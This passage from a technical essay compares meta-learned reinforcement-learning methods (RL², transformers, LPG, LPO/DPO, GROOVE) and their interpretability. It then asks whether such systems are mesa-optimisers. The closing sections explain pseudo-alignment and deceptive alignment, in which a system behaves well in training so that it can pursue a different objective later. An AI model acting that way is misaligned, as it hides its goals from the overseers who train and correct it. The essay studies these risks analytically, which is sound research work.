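| Gradient descent from random weights | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |

The transformer comes close to VSML without any built-in symmetry. The LSTM fails even on MNIST after training on more than 33 million tasks, so task diversity alone is not sufficient for generalisation.

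Kirsch and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of the *state*, meaning everything a learner can carry from earlier examples to its next prediction. The LSTM had 256 units, so it carried 512 numbers. A transformer with their default settings stores 2,048 numbers for each example, or about 200,000 by the end of the sequence. They trained several architectures with states of different sizes, including a version of VSML without its symmetries. Those with states of similar size performed similarly, even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

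This makes SymLA's results harder to interpret. SymLA also has a much larger state than an ordinary recurrent network that uses similar compute, so some of its advantage could come from memory. But a lack of memory can't explain why the recurrent network kept collecting hearts when doing so lost it points. It needed to remember only one fact about the task, and its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

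The classification experiments also leave out much of what makes reinforcement learning difficult. The transformer always received the correct label, didn't have to explore, and never had to work out which earlier action caused a reward. Gradient descent made only one update per example, whereas engineers normally reuse the data, so its scores understate what learning in weights can do with 99 examples.

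### In-context learners in new domains

Researchers have since used similar random matrices in reinforcement learning. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a way to project the observations and actions of different environments to a fixed size, so that one network can train on all of them. Every new projection creates a new task. *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this approach to a recurrent agent that trains on several environments with hidden state variables, and compares ordinary random projections with ones that introduce hierarchical structure.

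Learning in activations can work on tasks outside the training distribution, and the survey by Moeini and colleagues contains several examples. Laskin and colleagues tested their transformer on bandits with payouts chosen so that the best policies from training would do badly. Its regret was nearly as low as that of standard bandit algorithms. In another experiment, an agent trained on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot learned to balance the pole in CartPole.

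The evidence is weaker for more complicated domains. On ProcGen, in-context learners have had difficulty with games left out of training, especially without expert demonstrations. Some of the reported progress comes from an easier test that uses the training games with new textures or starting positions. Meta-World, which uses simulated robot arms, also leaves tasks out of training, with 45 kinds of task for training and five for testing. The success that Moeini and colleagues cite is on the 45 training kinds. As of early 2025, they knew of no demonstration on a physical robot.

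DeepMind's Disco57 rule seems to do better here, since it was discovered using only Atari games but trained successful agents on ProcGen. This is a different achievement, though, because Disco57 trains a new agent on the new game, whereas an in-context learner has to play it with frozen weights and whatever it can learn from its context.

### Choosing tasks for an update rule

Task diversity matters for update rules too. Oh and colleagues' Atari results for LPG couldn't distinguish the effect of the number of training environments from the effect of their kind, so Jackson and colleagues tested each separately. They drew random sets containing different numbers of grid worlds from one distribution, meta-trained LPG on each set, and used the resulting rules to train agents on four games from Min-Atar, a collection of simplified Atari games. Average performance rose with the number of grid worlds,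 and the correlation was significant on three of the four games.

The kind of task also mattered. Five hand-designed grid worlds, which required agents to deal with randomness and delayed rewards, produced a better rule than 64 random ones. Random sampling rarely produces a maze with a long path to the reward, for example, so training on random levels involves little hard exploration.

Jackson and colleagues' method, GROOVE, searches for useful levels automatically. It trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C on the same level, and calculates

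algorithmic regret = V(A2C) − V(learned rule),

where V is the return of the trained agent at the end of its lifetime. If A2C's agent earns 0.9 and the learned rule's agent earns 0.3, the level scores 0.6. A level that is impossible or trivial for both scores zero. GROOVE keeps a collection of high-scoring levels and returns to them during meta-training. AdA's outer loop similarly favoured tasks slightly beyond the agent's ability.

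On new grid worlds, LPG's agents fell below 75% of A2C's return almost three times as often as GROOVE's. The two methods performed about equally on the easier half of the levels. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on *Montezuma's Revenge*. GROOVE and LPG use the same update-rule architecture, so this is good evidence that the choice of training tasks affects how far a rule transfers. Both methods performed well below the best human-designed algorithms.

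Surprisingly, GROOVE did worse when it measured regret against the best possible policy instead of A2C. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this measure ignores how long a policy takes to learn, so it favours levels that are artificially difficult. Using A2C as the standard also has a drawback, because levels that A2C can't learn score zero or less. The outer loop therefore focuses on known weaknesses of the learned rule, but not on problems that human-designed algorithms also fail to solve. They also caution that their conclusions may not hold for training environments more complex than grid worlds.

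### Equal tasks and equal compute

No published experiment appears to train RL² and a learned update rule such as LPG on the same tasks, with the same experience and computation, and then test both on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison between MetaGenRL and RL² comes close, since both were trained on the same simulated robots. But MetaGenRL's agents also had a critic that learned by a human-designed method, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the learned rule alone. The classification table compares learning in activations with learning in weights, but its weight-update methods use ordinary gradient descent. Kirsch and colleagues compared SymLA only with a recurrent network, and Jackson and colleagues compared GROOVE with LPG.

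Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the algorithms were meta-trained on lifetimes of very different lengths. SymLA's settings for control tasks and grid worlds imply about 51 billion environment steps of meta-training, divided into roughly 100 million lifetimes of 500 steps. LPG used about ten billion steps, but each lifetime lasted between 1 million and 30 million steps, so there were at most about 10,000 lifetimes. SymLA was therefore trained far more than LPG on starting a new task, and far less on continuing to improve at it.

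A fair test could train both kinds of learner on GROOVE's grid worlds with equal budgets and record their returns on new tasks after 500, 50,000 and 5 million steps. A learner that adapts through its activations would probably lead at first and an update rule later, so a test at only one of these points could favour either. Including SymLA would show how much of any remaining gap comes from RL²'s lack of symmetries.

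## What can be inspected in each route

A researcher studying a learning agent may want to understand its learning algorithm, what it has learned so far in the current task, or its current policy. In LPG, the algorithm is in the update rule and the other two are in the agent's weights. In RL², the policy depends on the same frozen weights that implement the algorithm, so a researcher can't extract the algorithm from the network and study it alone.

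A learned update rule is separate from the network it trains, which makes some experiments easier, but the rule can still be as hard to understand as any other neural network.

### What separation allows

A researcher can query LPG's rule without running an agent by feeding it 20 made-up steps of experience. For example, if two sequences differed only in their final reward, the change in the multipliers π̂ would show how much credit the rule gives to earlier actions. Saved copies of the agent's weights record the rule's effects, so the researcher can run each copy to find out when the agent gained or lost a skill.

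RL² allows similar experiments, because a researcher can log its hidden state at every step, reset it, or restore an earlier one. Suppose a researcher copies a network after it has made ten pulls of a two-armed bandit. One copy then receives a win on the left arm and the other a loss. Any difference in their next action probabilities must come from that one result. The researcher can also examine the current policy without further learning by restoring the same hidden state before every test observation.

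Understanding an update rule is also not enough to understand the policy it produces. Ordinary gradient descent can be written in one line, yet the networks it trains are hard to interpret. A researcher with a complete account of LPG's rule would still have to study each agent's weights to find out what that agent had learned.

The rule itself may also be hard to understand. LPG's LSTM receives 120 numbers for 20 steps of experience, and a third of them come from predictions with no assigned meaning. Testing ten values of each input would take 10¹²⁰ combinations, whereas a rule with two inputs would need only 100, which fit easily on a graph.

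### A learned objective as a formula

The clearest success in interpreting a learned rule involved a rule with only two basic inputs. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues meta-learned one part of PPO and then replaced the resulting network with a formula.

PPO updates the policy several times on the same batch of experience, so it has to limit how far the policy moves from the one that collected the data. For an action with advantage A, let u be its new probability divided by its old one. In simplified form, the agent maximises the average of

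uA − f(u, A)

over its recent actions, where the *drift function* f penalises large changes. With a common setting, PPO's drift function removes any incentive to raise u above 1.2 when the advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.8 when the advantage is negative.

Lu and colleagues replaced f with a small neural network that started close to PPO's function. They designed the network so that f is never negative and its value and slope are zero at u = 1. Under these conditions, an idealised version of the algorithm provably never makes the policy worse and converges to an optimal one. The outer loop used evolution strategies to maximise the agent's final return on a single task, controlling the simulated four-legged robot Ant. The resulting algorithm, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), outperformed PPO on most of the robot tasks tested, including ones absent from meta-training.

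Since f depends only on u and A, Lu and colleagues could plot how strongly the objective pushes u up or down at every point. They found two main differences from PPO and wrote them as a formula:

f(u, A) = max(0, (u − 1)A − 2 tanh((u − 1)A/2)) if A ≥ 0,

f(u, A) = max(0, A log u − 0.6 tanh(A log u/0.6)) if A < 0.

For an action with A = −1, this formula lowers u to about 0.56 and pushes it back up if it falls further. An action with a probability of 0.5 would therefore drop to about 0.28 before the agent collects new data. PPO stops lowering the probability earlier, at 0.4, but doesn't push it back up if it overshoots. Lu and colleagues call the formula's upward correction *rollback*, and it keeps the agent from giving up too quickly on actions that currently look bad.

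For positive advantages, the slope of the objective falls gradually. At u = 3, it is 0.42 when A = 1 but 0.03 when A = 3. One reason for caution about very large advantages is that they may come from errors in the value function. Together, the two features keep the policy more random than PPO does, even though the objective has no explicit entropy bonus.

The formula, called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), matched the neural version's performance in the robot tasks. This is good evidence that the two features account for most of what made the learned function useful, but it doesn't show that the formula reproduces every update. The network also produced sharp changes in slope around u = 1, which Lu and colleagues suspect are artefacts of its design. They left these changes out of the formula because adding them did not improve performance.

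The success also depended much on choices made before meta-training. Lu and colleagues restricted the inputs partly to make the function easier to analyse, and a human-designed method still trained the value function that supplies A. When they meta-trained a drift function without starting near PPO, it learned some PPO-like clipping but performed much worse. Researchers have far more to explain in LPG because it leaves more for the outer loop to discover.

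### Rules with memory

A graph of a rule's outputs against its inputs is less informative when the rule has memory, because the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in supervised learning in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Their optimisers were recurrent networks that received the gradient for one parameter of another network and output the change in that parameter. They applied the same optimiser to each parameter separately, and each parameter had its own hidden state.

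With a fixed hidden state, such an optimiser is a function from a single number, the gradient, to a parameter update. The function's slope is the effective learning rate, which is how strongly the parameter responds to the gradient. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted this function at many hidden states for optimisers trained on four tasks, from linear regression to classifying handwritten digits.

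The curves flattened for large gradients, which prevents one extreme gradient from causing an extreme update. This is a soft version of a standard technique called *gradient clipping*. For two tasks, the effective learning rate also changed over time when the input gradient stayed at zero, so these optimisers had learned a schedule that ran without any information from the task. After several large gradients, the hidden state moved to a region where the slope was smaller, so the optimiser also adapted its learning rate to the gradients it had received.

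To find momentum, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for hidden states that stay still when the gradient is zero. Near such a state, the network behaves almost like a set of separate linear memories,

v ← βv + αg + constant,

where g is the gradient. This is the form of ordinary momentum, and in some of the learned optimisers one memory had almost exactly the β that worked best when researchers tuned momentum by hand.

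On the digit task, the optimiser used different learning rates for different layers, although it never received a parameter's location. Gradient sizes differed between layers, so the optimiser may have used them to tell layers apart. This evidence is correlational, however, and the optimiser may have responded to another property that varies with depth. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also say that they do not fully understand how the mechanisms fit together.

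Researchers could also analyse RL² by studying its fixed points, the states that stay unchanged from one step to the next, because this method comes from earlier work on ordinary recurrent networks. In a two-armed bandit, an RL² network has to respond to only four combinations of arm and result. Its algorithm may therefore be easier to analyse than LPG's rule, even though it shares a network with the policy. Likewise, Disco103's rule is separate from the agent, but the rule's own lifelong memory is still difficult to interpret.

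### Neural rules, formulas and code

Lu and colleagues wrote their formula by hand. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether automatic methods can turn learned rules into a readable form, and how much performance is lost when they do.

They started with neural rules trained by evolution strategies or meta-gradients. They then tried *distillation*, which trains a new model to reproduce an old one's outputs. Some new models were neural networks of the same size, and others had layers half as wide. A third version used an evolutionary search for a mathematical formula that fits the outputs. Distillation used synthetic inputs, so it required no further experience from the environments.

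The alternative was to have a language model, o3-mini, write the rule as code. It started from a human-designed algorithm and proposed one rule at a time, receiving a score for each before proposing the next. This search tested only tens of rules, whereas an earlier evolutionary search for an optimiser's formula had to test 30,000.

Goldie and colleagues applied these methods to LPO, LPG and two learned optimisers. One received only a parameter, its gradient and running averages of past gradients. The other, OPEN, also received inputs such as the parameter's depth in the network and how far training had progressed.

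| Learned rule | Inputs | Distilled formula | Language model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Two basic quantities | About as good as the network | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | Struggled | Best on training tasks and new ones |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 at each step | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
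| LPG | 19 at each step | Not tried | Not tried |

The formulas worked for LPO but scaled poorly to more inputs, and Goldie and colleagues didn't try them on rules with memory. Replacing LPG's memory with the last 20 steps of its 19 inputs would require a formula with 380 variables, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Goldie and colleagues couldn't use a language model for LPG either, because that search needs a good human-designed algorithm to start from, and none exists for predictions without an assigned meaning, such as LPG's.

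A readable formula can also be a bad account of the rule it came from. The formula for OPEN on Ant is short, and apart from random noise it uses only the *size* of one running average of past gradients. With rounded constants, it changes each parameter by

−0.00041(1 + c × noise),

where c stays between about 0.26 and 0.34. The direction of the gradient doesn't appear anywhere, so the formula shifts nearly every parameter the same way regardless of what would reduce the loss. It is easy to understand, but what the reader understands is the failed copy.

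Even the successful formulas for LPO are harder to follow than the one by Lu and colleagues. The formula for Ant nests several minimum and tanh functions and contains constants such as −0.19 and −0.53 with no obvious purpose. Lu and colleagues identified features of the learned function and then wrote a formula for them, whereas the automatic search selected formulas only for close numerical fit.

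The language model's code was easier to read, partly because it stayed close to familiar algorithms. In one search that started from PPO, the model's first proposal caused an error. The corrected version scored 0.975, compared with PPO's 0.970, and is also the best function that Goldie and colleagues list for Ant. It changes PPO's idea only slightly, by applying a squared penalty once log u moves too far in the direction that the advantage favours.

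Readable code allows checks that would be much harder with a network. On MinAtar, the best function from the language model was

f(u, A) = max(0, A[x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)]),

where x is log u divided by a constant. The expression in square brackets is never negative, so f is always zero when the advantage is negative. The function therefore puts no limit on how far an update can lower the probability of an action that turned out badly. The language model's comments in the code don't mention this, but a reader can find it with a line of algebra. Whether it matters in practice is a separate question that requires experiments.

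Goldie and colleagues summarise the methods as follows. The distilled versions need no extra samples beyond those used to train the original network.

| Method | Environment samples | Training time | Interpretability | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rule | High | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Distillation into a network of the same size | No extra | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Distillation into a smaller network | No extra | Medium | Bad | Good |
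| Distillation into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Medium | Bad |
| Code from a language model | Low | Fast | Good | Medium |

Copying a neural rule into another network of the same size sometimes improved its performance on new tasks, perhaps because distillation smooths out details specific to the training tasks. For LPG, copies of both sizes had higher average scores on MinAtar than the original, but their results varied more. The copied rules were no easier to read. Distilling OPEN with memory worked badly, probably because OPEN's memory runs for an agent's entire training, which can take tens of thousands of steps, while the copies learned from sequences of 20 or 100 steps.

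These results give qualified support for a trade-off between readability and the ability to use many inputs. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each rule only once, and the language model's optimisers had an advantage because their learning rate was tuned separately for each environment. The researchers also rated interpretability themselves. A stronger test would be to have people read a rule's formula or code and then predict its output on new inputs.

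### Update rules evolved as programs

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), language models rewrite a larger part of the learning algorithm. Each candidate is a program that computes the loss and can add its own networks and internal state. The agent's basic network, the optimiser and the training loop stay fixed.

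The language model either rewrites one component of an existing program or combines two programs. The search favours high-scoring programs as parents, and for combinations it also favours pairs whose code differs. A new program replaces the worst program in its group if it scores at least as well as the group's average.

To encourage new ideas, Sygkounas and colleagues prohibited actor-critic methods, bootstrapped targets and temporal-difference errors during the search. Such a restriction is much easier to enforce in code than in a neural rule. Oh and colleagues needed experiments to show that LPG, a neural rule, had learned to bootstrap. In a program, a reader can look for a target that contains a later prediction, although a complicated program might compute an equivalent in an unfamiliar form.

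Each candidate had to learn each of five control tasks five times, for a total of 25 training runs. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 processors, so a search of ten generations took around 300 hours. On a scale where 1 is the upper reference score, the best programs from GPT-5.2 reached 0.65 to 0.69 in the final generation, and those from Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues report that the selected programs, after further tuning of their constants, were competitive with established algorithms such as PPO and DQN.

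Researchers can read the steps of an update in code, but the consequences may still be hard to predict. The search scored each program by the best return its agent reached at any point in training, so a program could score well even if its agent later got much worse, and reading the loss function might not reveal this. If the program trains an extra network, the code shows how that network learns but not what it has learned.

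### Finding a quantity and showing that it matters

Researchers studying learning in activations look for parts of a learning algorithm inside the network, because there is no separate function to query or rewrite. Moeini and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the forward pass implements a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for *temporal-difference errors* in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict text. In the version they used, the error is

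δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and *Q-learning* updates its action values Q in proportion to it.

Llama first played a simplified two-step task. Its first choice led to one of two states but earned no reward, and its second choice earned one, so learning the first choice required connecting it with a later reward. Llama often found the best policy over 30 episodes, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. A Q-learning model described Llama's choices better than a model that considers only immediate rewards, and much better than one that tends to repeat earlier actions.

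This comparison covers only behaviour. To look inside the model, Demircan and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of features, most of which are zero for any input. Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers at every layer, and a concept is often spread across many of them. The autoencoders' features can be easier to match to a known quantity than the individual numbers are.

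In layer 34 of 80, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learner, which accounts for about a third of the variation in that error. Demircan and colleagues chose the best match among many features, so the correlation alone is modest evidence. When they set the feature to zero before each of Llama's choices, Llama earned less and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. Setting the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer to zero did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's.

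In another test, Llama read records of Q-learning agents learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next actions. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards, not just repeating the moves. Four features from different layers correlated at 0.75 or higher with the temporal-difference error. Removing them substantially reduced Llama's accuracy, while removing the features with the lowest correlations made little difference. Removing the four features also weakened the traces of Q-values and temporal-difference errors in later processing.

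Demircan and colleagues found a similar signal in a task without rewards, in which Llama predicted the next location on a random walk through a network. The signal was a feature related to the errors of a method that learns which locations tend to follow one another. When they deactivated it, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%.

These interventions are much better evidence than correlation alone that the features contribute to the task, but they don't fully establish that Llama uses the features to perform temporal-difference learning. A feature that signals surprise or a recent reward would also correlate with the temporal-difference error, and removing it could hurt performance. The control features had the lowest correlations, so they may have carried little task-relevant information.

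A stronger test would change the feature by a specific amount. Suppose the estimate for an action is 0.4, and the action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The error is 0.6, and with a step size of 0.5 the estimate should rise to 0.7. If a researcher sets the feature to the level that normally accompanies an error of 0.2, the estimate should rise only to 0.5. If Llama's later preference for the action weakened by the matching amount, this would be good evidence that the feature works as an error in a learning rule.

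Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they had to train new autoencoders for each task and tested only one language model in detail. They identified some important signals but did not trace how Llama computes the error-like features or uses them to update its estimates, so most of the learning algorithm remains unexplained.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examines how language models predict sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes at random and affects each symbol. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the relevant quantity accurately, but intervening on the corresponding activations did not produce the expected effect. The quantity was present in a form the probe could read, but there was no evidence that the model used it in that form. In a more extreme case, Mikulik and colleagues had recovered bandit counts even from untrained networks.

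The same distinction applies to LPG, where Oh and colleagues could decode values from an agent's predictions. The next experiment is simple in LPG because the rule is separate from the agent and takes the predictions as explicit inputs. A researcher can replace the prediction for the last state with one from a state close to a reward, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in π̂ for earlier actions. With Llama or RL², the researcher first has to find where the network represents the corresponding quantity, and then change it without disturbing anything else.

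## Whether either route produces a mesa-optimiser

Whether a learned system is a mesa-optimiser depends on how it computes its outputs, which the experiments on Llama show is hard to establish. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because a system that runs its own search may search for the wrong thing, even if its designers chose a sensible training objective.

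### The definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A *base optimiser* is the process that produces a learned system, selecting it according to a *base objective*. If the learned system is itself an optimiser, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, and the objective it uses in its own search is its *mesa-objective*. In RL², the base optimiser is the outer loop and the base objective is the reward over a lifetime. Programmers choose the base objective but don't specify the mesa-objective, which only has to produce good scores on the training tasks.

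The definition depends on how a system works internally. A chess program that scores the positions its moves lead to is searching, but a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not. Hubinger and colleagues use *behavioural objective* for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and even a bottle cap has one. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define, and called the paper's definition very mechanistic.

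A system can therefore learn within a task without being an optimiser in this sense. For example, a bandit player might repeat its last choice after a win and switch arms after a loss. If the two arms pay out with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, this player chooses the better arm on 80% of pulls in the long run and averages 0.68 per pull, compared with 0.5 for random play. It uses its rewards to improve, but it stores only the last pull and never compares options. Conversely, a chess program can search before every move and learn nothing from one game to the next.

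Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish mesa-optimisation from *meta-optimisation*, in which the task itself is to produce a good optimiser. LPG's outer loop is meta-optimisation, so the update rule it produces is a learned optimiser but not a mesa-optimiser in their sense. The agent that the rule trains could still be a mesa-optimiser. RL² is harder to classify, because its designers wanted a learning algorithm but let training for reward determine how the network implemented it. Hubinger and colleagues thought that work like RL² seemed closer to producing mesa-optimisers than any other machine learning research at the time.

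### Why training might favour an inner search

Their paper includes a simple model of when a base optimiser gains by producing a system that searches. Suppose there are N tasks and each needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits of optimisation power, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on producing a system that can do x bits of search in any task, and divides the rest between the tasks. Each task then gets

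(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x, inner search is a waste when there are fewer than ten tasks. With 100 tasks, a system that never searches gets 10 bits per task, while one that relies entirely on search gets 100.

Under this model, meta-training on many tasks seems to favour search. But the number of tasks can overstate how many different behaviours the agent needs. A two-armed bandit has infinitely many possible pairs of payout probabilities, yet the agent only needs to settle on the left or right arm. Mazes with different layouts fit the model's assumption better, because the right route in one maze is usually useless in another.

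A network with memory can store intermediate results and spread a long computation over several steps, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make mesa-optimisers more likely. They describe a network that keeps its state between episodes as completely hypothetical. RL² had already kept its state between episodes within a lifetime, although its outer loop scored each lifetime as a whole.

### The argument for RL² agents

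The case for calling an RL² agent a mesa-optimiser has four steps:

1. The agent gets better at a new task while its weights stay fixed.
2. Getting better requires optimisation inside the network.
3. This optimisation has an internal objective.
4. The objective may differ from the reward that the outer loop maximised.

The experiments with RL² support the first step for many networks, though a network trained on a biased bandit may simply favour one arm.

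The second step uses "optimisation" loosely. The player that switches arms after a loss does no internal search, but it still gets better results than random play. A player that estimates each arm's payout and pulls the arm with the higher estimate is a borderline case, because it scores two options and picks one, which on a literal reading is search. If that is enough, many simple programs are optimisers, and being an optimiser is little evidence of danger.

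Even if a network does search, it may not be searching for reward. The outer loop maximises reward, but an RL² network also receives reward as an input. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a base objective that becomes part of the system's own objective and one that the system only models as a fact about its situation. In the eleven-armed bandit, for example, the last arm's reward matters mainly because it identifies the good arm. A network can use reward purely as information and still behave in ordinary bandits as if it were trying to maximise reward.

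The fourth step is plausible once the first three hold. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors, where every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red objects does just as well in training as one that seeks doors. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the agent that seeks red objects may skilfully find them and ignore the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent *pseudo-aligned*.

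*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats *deceptive alignment* as the most worrying case, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different objective later. The system would need an objective that extends across updates to its own weights, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Training an RL² network on bandit tasks does little to encourage an objective of that kind, because the network's memory resets after every lifetime and its actions don't affect the tasks in later ones.

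### Could the agent be a lookup table?

A Bayes-optimal player of a two-armed bandit needs only four counts, the wins and losses on each arm, to choose its next pull. Over 100 pulls, there are 4,421,275 possible sets of counts it could face when choosing a pull. A programmer could work backwards from the last pull, find the best choice for each set, and store it in a table. An agent that looks up its choices in this table plays perfectly without searching, because the programmer did all the searching when making the table.

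The outer loop of RL² could do the optimisation during training, so that the trained network contains only the results. Hubinger and colleagues think this usually happens when training uses far more computation than running the system. The base optimiser, here the outer loop, then does most of the optimisation, and the learned system is a set of well-tuned heuristics.

One reply is that the network is too small to contain such a table. Wang and colleagues used 48 hidden units. An LSTM of that size with four inputs has about 10,000 weights, or roughly 330,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. A table with one bit per choice needs 4.4 million bits, so the network must use a more compact method. Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure for compact solutions favours mesa-optimisers, because instructions for a search can be much shorter than a list of its results.

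But a compact method could be a short formula rather than a search. Under the best strategy, wins make an arm more attractive and losses make it less so, and a formula could capture most of this pattern. A network of this size also does too little computation to plan exactly. It performs about 10,000 multiplications per pull, or a million over the whole lifetime, whereas working backwards from the last pull means evaluating all 4.4 million sets of counts. The network could still look a few pulls ahead, but a learned formula is the simpler explanation of its behaviour on the two-armed bandit.

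Another reply is that a searcher can work out an answer in an unfamiliar situation, where a lookup table may not contain one. This is a good reason to test agents outside their training distribution, but success there is not conclusive either, because the switching rule works for any two payout probabilities, including unfamiliar ones. For RL² agents in general, the lookup objection shows that near-optimal behaviour is weak evidence of internal search. It doesn't show that search is absent, especially in more complicated tasks such as mazes.

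### The dispute on the Alignment Forum

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum. Botvinick is a neuroscientist who worked on DeepMind's version of RL², and the post presented the results of that work as relevant to mesa-optimisation.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the network learns through changes in its activations. But he argued that anyone who knew the basic theory should have expected this result, because good play on a bandit requires the agent to remember its rewards, and reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal policies. He thought the result provided almost no evidence that the network's weights encode a search algorithm. Hubinger agreed that it was neither new nor informative about the network's internal structure.

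The post's author found this hard to reconcile with the statement in Hubinger's own paper that such research was the closest to producing mesa-optimisers. The two claims are compatible, because research can come closer than any other work to producing a mesa-optimiser and still not produce one.

The author also argued that an RL² agent could hardly find its way through a maze so quickly without something that deserves to be called search. Here the author conflates two kinds of search. An agent that walks through a maze until it finds the target is searching the maze, but Hubinger and colleagues mean a search through possible plans inside the network. To do better in the second episode, the agent must remember something about the target or the route, which it could do without comparing alternative routes.

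A stronger point was that the network behaved like a planner in the two-step task, although a fixed response to rewards could also explain this. The author also drew on Botvinick's theory that the prefrontal cortex learns in a similar way. If the theory is right and the cortex performs search, larger systems of this type might also perform search. Both conditions are uncertain, and even if they hold, we could not infer from them what a small bandit network does.

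Another commenter, Vaniver, questioned how much the distinction matters, since a system built from parts that don't search may still closely approximate the results of search. Vaniver also pointed out that safety guarantees sometimes rely on a system lacking some capability, which the system may acquire later if it can learn while in use. This is a good reason to care about learning in activations, whether or not the learner is a mesa-optimiser.

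The experiments measured behaviour, but Hubinger defines a mesa-optimiser by its mechanism. Shah was therefore right that the experiments don't demonstrate a mesa-optimiser, though they can't rule one out either.

### Transformers that reduce an inner loss

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, examined the mechanism directly. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each item is a vector produced from the previous one by a hidden matrix. To predict well, the transformer has to estimate this matrix from the items it has read.

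Their hypothesis was that it does so by reducing the loss

L(Φ) = ½ Σⱼ ‖sⱼ₊₁ − Φsⱼ‖²,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the items and Φ is the current estimate of the matrix. Suppose the items are single numbers and the transformer has read 1, 2 and 4. This gives two examples, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4. If Φ starts at 0, the gradient of the loss is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises Φ to 1, so the prediction for the next number is 4. A second step gives Φ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6, and further steps approach the correct values of 2 and 8.

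von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out one such step. Φ is then a kind of fast weight, which exists only in the network's activations. After training, a single layer matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly, both in its outputs and in the structure of its weights. Deeper networks combined this process with another that transforms the inputs to make later steps more effective.

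The evidence for ordinary transformers is less direct but substantial. The first layer combined neighbouring items, which provides the pairs used in the loss. Linear probes recovered the next item with increasing accuracy in later layers, as expected if each layer improves the prediction. The errors of transformers with three and seven layers also closely followed those of the theoretical algorithm after the same number of steps. The match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers.

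They call the mechanism a mesa-optimiser to emphasise that training produced it. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through parameters, so gradient descent inside a network arguably meets their definition. But the network may compute only the gradient of L and never its value, and it is debatable whether that counts as explicitly representing an objective. Liu and colleagues' experiments with reversed gradients also show that an inner loss can be a poor description of what a layer does.

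A larger difference is that this inner optimiser adjusts a model of the sequence to reduce prediction error, rather than comparing actions by their effects on the world. The outer loop has much the same objective when it trains the whole network. The result shows that gradient-based learning can arise inside a transformer, but it is not evidence that an in-context reinforcement-learning agent has a goal of its own.

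One of their tests revealed a small mismatch. After training, they gave the transformers regression tasks in which each input x is followed by its label y. The transformers could learn these tasks from examples, although they had not trained on them. But they still paired every item with the next one, so they also treated each label as if it predicted the following input, which adds n − 1 false pairs for n examples. The frozen network kept reducing an inner loss that suited the training sequences but not the new task. This resembles pseudo-alignment in form, though the only consequence is a worse prediction.

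### Update rules and the agents they train

With a learned update rule, a mismatch can occur in two places. The rule's updates may favour something other than the reward it receives, and the agent may acquire an objective that differs from what the updates favour.

A meta-learned update rule can steer an agent away from maximising reward without containing a search. For example, LPG's outer loop trains its rule with truncated meta-gradients, which could bias the rule towards quick progress at the expense of the final return. LPG's rule also lacks the memory to carry out a plan of its own over a whole lifetime, though Disco103 has such a memory.

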